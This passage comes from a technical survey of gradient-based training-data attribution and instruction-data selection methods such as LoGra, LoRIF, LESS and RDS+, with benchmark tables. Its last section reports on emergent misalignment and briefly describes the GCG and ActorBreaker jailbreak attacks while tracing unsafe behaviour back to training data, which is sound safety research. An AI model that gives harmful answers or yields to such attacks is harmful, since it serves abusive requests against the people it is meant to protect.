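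The comparison also leaves out the pass that computes and saves the gradients, which takes about 59 hours at the reported 4,696 tokens per second. Scoring 256 queries then takes under two hours, while Choe and colleagues estimate 11,300 hours for EK-FAC. Counting that pass, LoGra is about 185 times as fast for the first 256 queries, and the ratio approaches 6,500 only after many more batches.

The EK-FAC baseline was probably slower than necessary. It recomputed every training gradient for each batch of four queries. Choe and colleagues do not mention the rank-32 compression of query gradients that Grosse and colleagues used, which would fit many more queries into the same memory. If recomputing gradients takes most of the time, this compression could cut the 11,300 hours to a few hundred. LoGra would still be much faster for later queries, which need no further pass over the training data.

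The drawback of LoGra is that it uses 3.5 TB of disk space, compared with 89 GB for EK-FAC's matrices. The text itself takes only about 4 GB. At the same rate, LoGra would need more than 50 petabytes for the 15 trillion tokens of Llama 3's pretraining data.

### Storing less: LoRIF

A larger projection gives more accurate scores, but it also enlarges the saved gradients, and reading them from disk already takes most of LoGra's time. The Hessian approximation, which has k² entries per layer, grows too. *LoRIF* shrinks both the saved gradients and the Hessian approximation.

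LoRIF saves storage by approximating each compressed gradient matrix as the product of two thin matrices. At rank 1, a 64-by-64 matrix becomes two vectors of 64 numbers, so 128 numbers replace 4,096. This can allow a larger projection, since a 1,024-by-1,024 matrix at rank 1 takes 2,048 numbers, half of what LoGra needs for a 64-by-64 matrix.

To account for curvature, LoRIF finds the r steepest directions among the compressed training gradients and divides the gradient's component along each one by the curvature in that direction plus λ. It divides the rest of the gradient by λ alone, as if the loss were flat there. Arnoldi would drop the rest, but LoRIF keeps it as a plain dot product.

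*LoRIF* compares the methods on GPT2-small, with 233,000 training sequences and 487 queries. LoGra and LoRIF appear at three sizes each:

| Method | LDS | Storage | Time for all queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 0.394 | 2.1 GiB | 20 hours |
| LoRIF, large | 0.343 | 511 GiB | 287 s |
| LoGra, large | 0.312 | 575 GiB | 211 s |
| TrackStar | 0.262 | 575 GiB | 241 s |
| Gradient dot product | 0.058 | 575 GiB | 210 s |
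| LoGra, medium | 0.214 | 144 GiB | 56 s |
| LoRIF, medium | 0.207 | 17 GiB | 26 s |
| LoRIF, small | 0.139 | 4.1 GiB | 2.9 s |
| LoGra, small | 0.137 | 36 GiB | 16 s |

EK-FAC is the most accurate and needs the least storage, so it remains a sensible choice for a few important queries. LoRIF helps most clearly at the medium and small sizes, where it nearly matches LoGra's accuracy with about a ninth of the storage. Its large version is more accurate than LoGra's but takes six hours to prepare, while LoGra's takes 37 minutes. The dot product did far worse than the large LoGra with the same compressed gradients, so most of LoGra's accuracy on this test comes from using the curvature.

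Like LoGra, TrackStar compresses gradients from both sides, but it estimates curvature from query gradients as well as training gradients, and it scales every gradient to length one. Its designers mainly wanted to trace facts.

GraSS, another recent method, speeds up compression by discarding entries before projecting, but the vectors it saves are no smaller for the same projection dimension. With 17 GiB of storage, its version for linear layers reached an LDS of 0.097, less than half of LoRIF's.

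*LoRIF* also tests the scores by removing single examples and retraining. The average rank correlation between scores and measured effects was 0.397 for LoRIF and 0.365 for LoGra. LoRIF also did better than LoGra on LDS, but both methods' correlations in this test are modest even after averaging over seeds.

### Results on larger models

For larger models, *LoRIF* reports the tail-patch score, with 1,000 queries per model:

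| Model | Method | Tail-patch score | Storage | Time for all queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | LoGra | 0.546% | 1,639 GiB | 782 s |
| OLMo-3-7B | LoRIF, small | 0.495% | 81 GiB | 36 s |
| OLMo-3-7B | LoRIF, large | 0.986% | 647 GiB | 470 s |
| Apertus-70B | LoGra | 0.177% | 1,815 GiB | 1,088 s |
| Apertus-70B | LoRIF, small | 0.262% | 334 GiB | 223 s |
| Apertus-70B | LoRIF, large | 0.391% | 1,335 GiB | 844 s |

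The scores are comparable only within each model, because the extra training step used 8 examples for OLMo and 48 for Apertus. On OLMo, the gradient dot product scored 0.411%, much closer to LoGra's score than it was on LDS. This fits the earlier concern that the tail-patch test favours methods that leave out the Hessian, although the models and data also differ between the two comparisons.

In a separate comparison, a language model rated how relevant the top-ranked example was to each query, though relevance is again only a proxy for influence. On Apertus, the rating model rated 16% of LoRIF's top results as completely irrelevant, compared with 41% of LoGra's.

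These large tests cover supervised fine-tuning data, not pretraining data. The OLMo test used 2.2 million examples of at most 1,024 tokens each, and computing their gradients took about 68 hours on one H200 GPU. At that rate, a trillion tokens of pretraining text would take at least 30,000 GPU-hours. The small LoRIF store would grow to only about 40 TB, so computing the gradients would be a bigger obstacle than disk space.

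## Choosing instruction-tuning data by gradient similarity: LESS

Attribution scores can also help developers choose data before training. Instruction tuning fine-tunes a pretrained model on requests paired with good responses. Public collections hold hundreds of thousands of these pairs, and a developer who wants one skill may do better by training on a small, relevant subset. In *LESS*, Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024) start from a few examples of that skill and try to pick the most useful 5% of about 270,000 instruction examples.

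### From one training step to a score

LESS builds on TracIn, a method from *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (2020). Instead of estimating how the final parameters would shift, TracIn starts from the effect of a single training step. One step of plain gradient descent on example z, with learning rate η, moves the parameters to

θ′ = θ − η∇L(z).

If the step is small, the query's loss changes by roughly its own gradient times the change in the parameters:

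L(q, θ′) − L(q, θ) ≈ −η ∇L(q)ᵀ∇L(z).

The loss therefore falls in proportion to the gradient dot product, so a positive score again means z helps. TracIn sums these dot products over the training run, in practice at a few saved checkpoints. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, warns that using selected checkpoints may make the estimate less accurate.

The formula leaves out the Hessian, so there is nothing to invert, but the score doesn't capture the full effect of removing an example. Removing one early in training would change every later step, and the sum ignores those changes. Xia and colleagues write that this kind of score "does not permit counterfactual reasoning", except about one step at a time. This limitation matters less for choosing data than for explaining an output, because developers can train on the chosen examples and measure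 the result. But a good result from 13,500 examples together doesn't show that any particular example mattered.

### Two changes for instruction tuning

Developers usually fine-tune language models with Adam instead of plain gradient descent. For each parameter, Adam keeps a running average of the gradient and another of its square, and it updates the parameter using the first divided by the square root of the second. This division roughly corrects for curvature by shrinking the steps of parameters whose gradients are usually large, though it treats each parameter separately. LESS replaces the training example's gradient with the update that Adam would make on that example. In one test, this helped a little, raising the average score over three benchmarks from 49.7 with the plain gradient to 50.5.

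Replacing the dot product with cosine similarity made a larger difference. The loss on a response is an average over its tokens, and the gradients of different tokens partly cancel, so long responses tend to have smaller gradients than short ones. The dot product therefore favours short responses. Cosine similarity scales both vectors to length one before taking their dot product.

Suppose the query gradient is (1, 0), a short answer has the gradient (4, 3) and a long one has (0.9, 0.1). The short answer has the larger dot product with the query, 4 versus 0.9, although its gradient points well away from the query's. Its cosine similarity is lower, 0.80 versus 0.99.

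When Xia and colleagues used dot products to choose data for a set of reasoning tasks, the chosen examples were less than a fifth as long as random ones. Across the three benchmarks, the dot-product selections gave an average score of 45.7, slightly below the 46.0 for random data, while cosine similarity gave 49.3. However, cosine similarity discards some information by scaling the gradients to the same length, because an example that the model handles badly has a large gradient and would change the model more. The scaled score measures how closely the gradients' directions agree and no longer estimates how far the loss would fall.

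### The procedure

The checkpoints in the formula depend on the training data, which is what the method is supposed to choose. Xia and colleagues get around this circularity with a short warm-up run on random data:

1. Train the model with LoRA on a random 5% of the pool for four epochs, saving a checkpoint and Adam's running averages after each epoch.
2. At each checkpoint, compute Adam's update for every example in the pool, compress it to 8,192 numbers with a random projection, and save it.
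3. Divide the target examples into subtasks, such as the languages of a multilingual test, and average the compressed gradients within each subtask.
4. Compute the cosine similarity between each training example and each subtask at every checkpoint, and add up the four values, weighted by learning rate. An example's final score is its score on the best-matching subtask.
5. Train the target model on the 5% of examples with the highest scores.

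The saved vectors take up 270,679 examples × 4 checkpoints × 8,192 numbers × 2 bytes, or 17.7 GB. Without the projection, each vector would have 135 million numbers for Llama-2-7B, and together they would take up about 290 terabytes. On one A100 GPU, the warm-up took 6 hours and computing the gradients took 48. Once the vectors are saved, scoring them for a new target task takes less than a minute.

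### Results

Xia and colleagues tested LESS on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects), TyDiQA (questions about a passage, in nine languages) and BBH (difficult reasoning tasks). They used 285, 9 and 69 target examples, respectively.

| Model | Benchmark | Random 5% | LESS 5%, own gradients | LESS 5%, Llama-2-7B's gradients | Full dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | MMLU | 46.5 | 50.2 | – | 51.6 |
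| Llama-2-7B | TyDiQA | 52.7 | 56.2 | – | 54.0 |
| Llama-2-7B | BBH | 38.9 | 41.5 | – | 43.2 |
| Llama-2-13B | MMLU | 53.4 | 54.0 | 54.6 | 54.5 |
| Llama-2-13B | TyDiQA | 53.0 | 54.6 | 57.5 | 54.3 |
| Llama-2-13B | BBH | 47.0 | 50.6 | 49.9 | 50.8 |
| Mistral-7B | MMLU | 60.0 | 61.8 | 60.6 | 60.4 |
| Mistral-7B | TyDiQA | 56.9 | 60.3 | 61.7 | 57.7 |
| Mistral-7B | BBH | 54.5 | 56.0 | 56.0 | 53.0 |

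Selection with the target model's own gradients beat random choice by 0.6 to 3.7 points, and it beat the full dataset in five of the nine cases. On MMLU, however, Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B scored higher before instruction tuning (55.3 and 62.4) than after training on the examples LESS chose. A 5% selection can also be too small. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, training on the LESS selection gave a score of 21.0, compared with 30.5 for the full dataset, probably because the pool contains many similar problems.

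Using Llama-2-7B's gradients to choose data for the other two models worked about as well as using those models' own gradients, and worked better in three of six cases. Developers can therefore save computation by choosing data with a smaller model. This result also suggests that the scores depend more on the data and the task than on the model. But transfer can fail. When small Pythia models were used to choose Llama-2-7B's training data for TyDiQA, the results ranged from 48.7 to 53.0, compared with 52.7 for random data.

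The warm-up was essential. Gradients from the original Llama-2-7B gave an average of 46.2, barely above random choice. A warm-up on 5% of the data raised the average to 49.3, and a warm-up on all the data raised it to 50.5. Using one checkpoint instead of four gave an average of 47.8.

Xia and colleagues also read some of the chosen examples. For a Bengali question about a passage, BM25 picked a Bengali fill-in-the-blank exercise, while LESS picked an English question about a passage. In this case at least, LESS matched the kind of task rather than the language.

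LESS scores each example separately, so two copies of a useful example both rank highly, even though the second adds little. It also selects examples that should lower the loss on the target examples, but Xia and colleagues found that accuracy did not always rise as the loss fell during training.

### Comparisons with less expensive methods

The obvious alternative, which needs no gradients, is to compare the model's internal representations of the examples. Xia and colleagues tried this with the final-layer representation of the last token, and it did worse than random selection on all three benchmarks. Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found the opposite in *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*. Their version, RDS+, averages the final-layer representations of all tokens, with more weight on later ones, and ranks examples by cosine similarity.

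For each of seven tasks, they chose 10,000 examples from a pool of 200,000 and fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on them. The average score was 46.4 for RDS+, 44.2 for LESS and 42.2 for random selection balanced across data sources. About four-fifths of the gap between RDS+ and LESS comes from one coding test with 148 problems, where RDS+ scored 31.8 and LESS 19.6. LESS was better on TyDiQA, 57.5 to 52.3. The RDS+ and LESS scores each come from a single training run, so their ranking is less certain than the averages suggest.

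The weighted average over tokens does not explain the disagreement between the two papers. When Ivison and colleagues used only the last token, as Xia and colleagues had, the score was 45.4, still above LESS. They also used a different data pool and a different selection rule, which takes the best match for each target example in turn.

*A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (2026) suggests that how well LESS compares with other methods depends on the candidate pool. With one pool and the selection rule held fixed, LESS gave the lowest loss on the target examples at every budget from 500 to 10,000 examples, and it outperformed representation-based selection on most tasks. When the pool was Dolci Instruct instead, RDS+ and an embedding model matched or beat LESS on benchmark scores.

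RDS+ has a clearer advantage in computation. By Ivison and colleagues' formulas, LESS needs about 4.5 times as much computation as RDS+ to score a pool, even with three checkpoints instead of four. LESS required too much computation for them to run it on their full pool of 5.8 million examples. RDS+ improved from 46.4 to 50.5 when it chose its 10,000 examples from that pool, while balanced random choice scored 41.1. Searching all of a large pool with a simple method was more useful than searching a small part of it with gradients. Representation-based methods have also improved since then. In *On Representation Redundancy in Large-Scale Instruction Tuning Data Selection* (2026), a method that compresses the representations beat RDS+ by 1.36 points when choosing 70,000 examples from 2 million, and by 1.54 when choosing 100,000.

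Scoring a pool at four checkpoints should take about as much computation as training on all of it for four epochs. In Xia and colleagues' timings, however, computing the gradients took 48 hours, while four epochs on the full dataset would have taken 120 hours at the speed of their warm-up. Either way, much of the saving from training on 5% of the data disappears if the stored gradients are used for only one task.

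*Compute-Constrained Data Selection* (Yin and Rush, 2024) measured this trade-off by training more than 600 models and counting the computation for both selection and training. LESS gave the best results for a fixed number of training examples, but BM25 and a small embedding model did better for a fixed amount of total computation when the trained model had 7 or 13 billion parameters. LESS needed about 190 times as much computation for selection as the embedding model.

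LESS became competitive when a 7-billion-parameter model chose data for a 70-billion-parameter model. Yin and Rush estimate that, for LESS to be competitive, the trained model must be about ten times as large as the model that computes the gradients. Reusing the gradients across target tasks also helps, but when both models had 7 billion parameters, LESS needed about 20 tasks to outperform the alternatives.

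### Rewording the target examples

If LESS responds to the skill in the target examples, rewording those examples should barely change which training examples it selects. In *Robust LLM Data Selection via Content-Invariant Gradient Attribution*, Gu, Pang and Shen (2026) tested this with five versions of each target set that differed only in wording or formatting. They measured the overlap between two selections as the number of examples in both divided by the number in either.

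For LESS, the average overlap over five benchmarks was 48% with Llama-2-7B and 40% with Qwen3-4B. An overlap of 48% means that two selections of equal size share about 65% of their examples. The lowest overlap was 13%, for maths problems with Qwen3-4B, which means that two selections share less than a quarter of their examples. Much of what LESS chooses therefore depends on how the target examples are phrased.

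Their alternative, CIGA, selects a single layer whose updates are large but change little when the wording changes. It ranks the training examples by gradient similarity in that layer and combines this ranking with one from a text-embedding model. The average overlap rose to 58% and 49%, which is still far from stable.

Gu and colleagues also trained models on the selected data. CIGA beat random choice by an average of 2.1 points with Llama-2-7B and 1.0 with Qwen3-4B, while LESS beat it by 0.7 and 0.6. CIGA's advantage over LESS was statistically significant only with Llama-2-7B. LESS did much worse here than in its original paper. With Llama-2-7B, it gained 5.1 points on TyDiQA but fell below random choice on MMLU and BBH.

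CIGA took 21.4 GPU-hours and LESS took 74.1. Nearly all of the difference comes from using one checkpoint instead of four, since a quarter of LESS's time is about 18.5 hours. Using a single layer improves stability more than speed.

### Tracing safety problems to training data

Gradient similarity can also identify data to remove. Fine-tuning on ordinary instruction data sometimes makes a model more likely to comply with harmful requests, even when no training example looks harmful. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) looked for the examples responsible. Their method, SimpleLoRIF, stores gradients in LoRIF's compressed form but drops the curvature correction and uses only the last four transformer blocks.

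They first tried it on emergent misalignment, where a model fine-tuned to write insecure code also starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. They collected harmful answers from two such models and compared their gradients with those of 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure code examples. A randomly chosen insecure example scored higher than a randomly chosen secure one 86.5% of the time for a Mistral model, but only 60.4% of the time for a Qwen model (chance is 50%). They computed the gradients on models that were already misaligned, so this test does not show that the method could have predicted the misalignment.

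Reddy and colleagues then applied the method to Tulu 3, a public collection of 939,343 instruction examples. Computing all the gradients with a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model took about an hour on eight H100 GPUs. They removed the 20% of examples most similar to a set of 43,469 unsafe responses and fine-tuned four models on the rest, with three random seeds each.

The main test was GCG, an attack that appends an optimised string of characters to a harmful request. These are the shares of attacks that succeeded:

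| Model | Full dataset | Random 20% removed | 20% removed by a language-model judge | 20% removed by SimpleLoRIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% | 52.0% | 47.3% | 37.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.0% | 40.0% | 39.0% | 30.3% |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48.3% | 48.0% | 46.3% | 41.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7% | 9.7% | 8.7% | 7.0% |

The paper's headline 22% reduction is the relative size of the fall from 47.7% to 37.0%. Against ActorBreaker, which spreads a harmful request over several innocent-looking messages, the success rate fell by 3 to 7 points. Scores on general knowledge, coding and maths mostly stayed about the same.

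This is stronger evidence than similarity scores alone, because Reddy and colleagues retrained the models without the suspected data and compared them with models trained without a random 20%. The comparison shows that the removed group as a whole made the models less safe, but not which examples were responsible. The filter also removed about 40% of WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix, two subsets meant to make models safer, including some plain refusals. These may have been removed because they shared a topic with the unsafe responses. In other subsets, the filter removed simple coding requests and maths solutions with failed code more often than other examples of the same kind. Reddy and colleagues suggest that direct answers may teach a model to comply immediately, but they have not tested this by removing only such examples.
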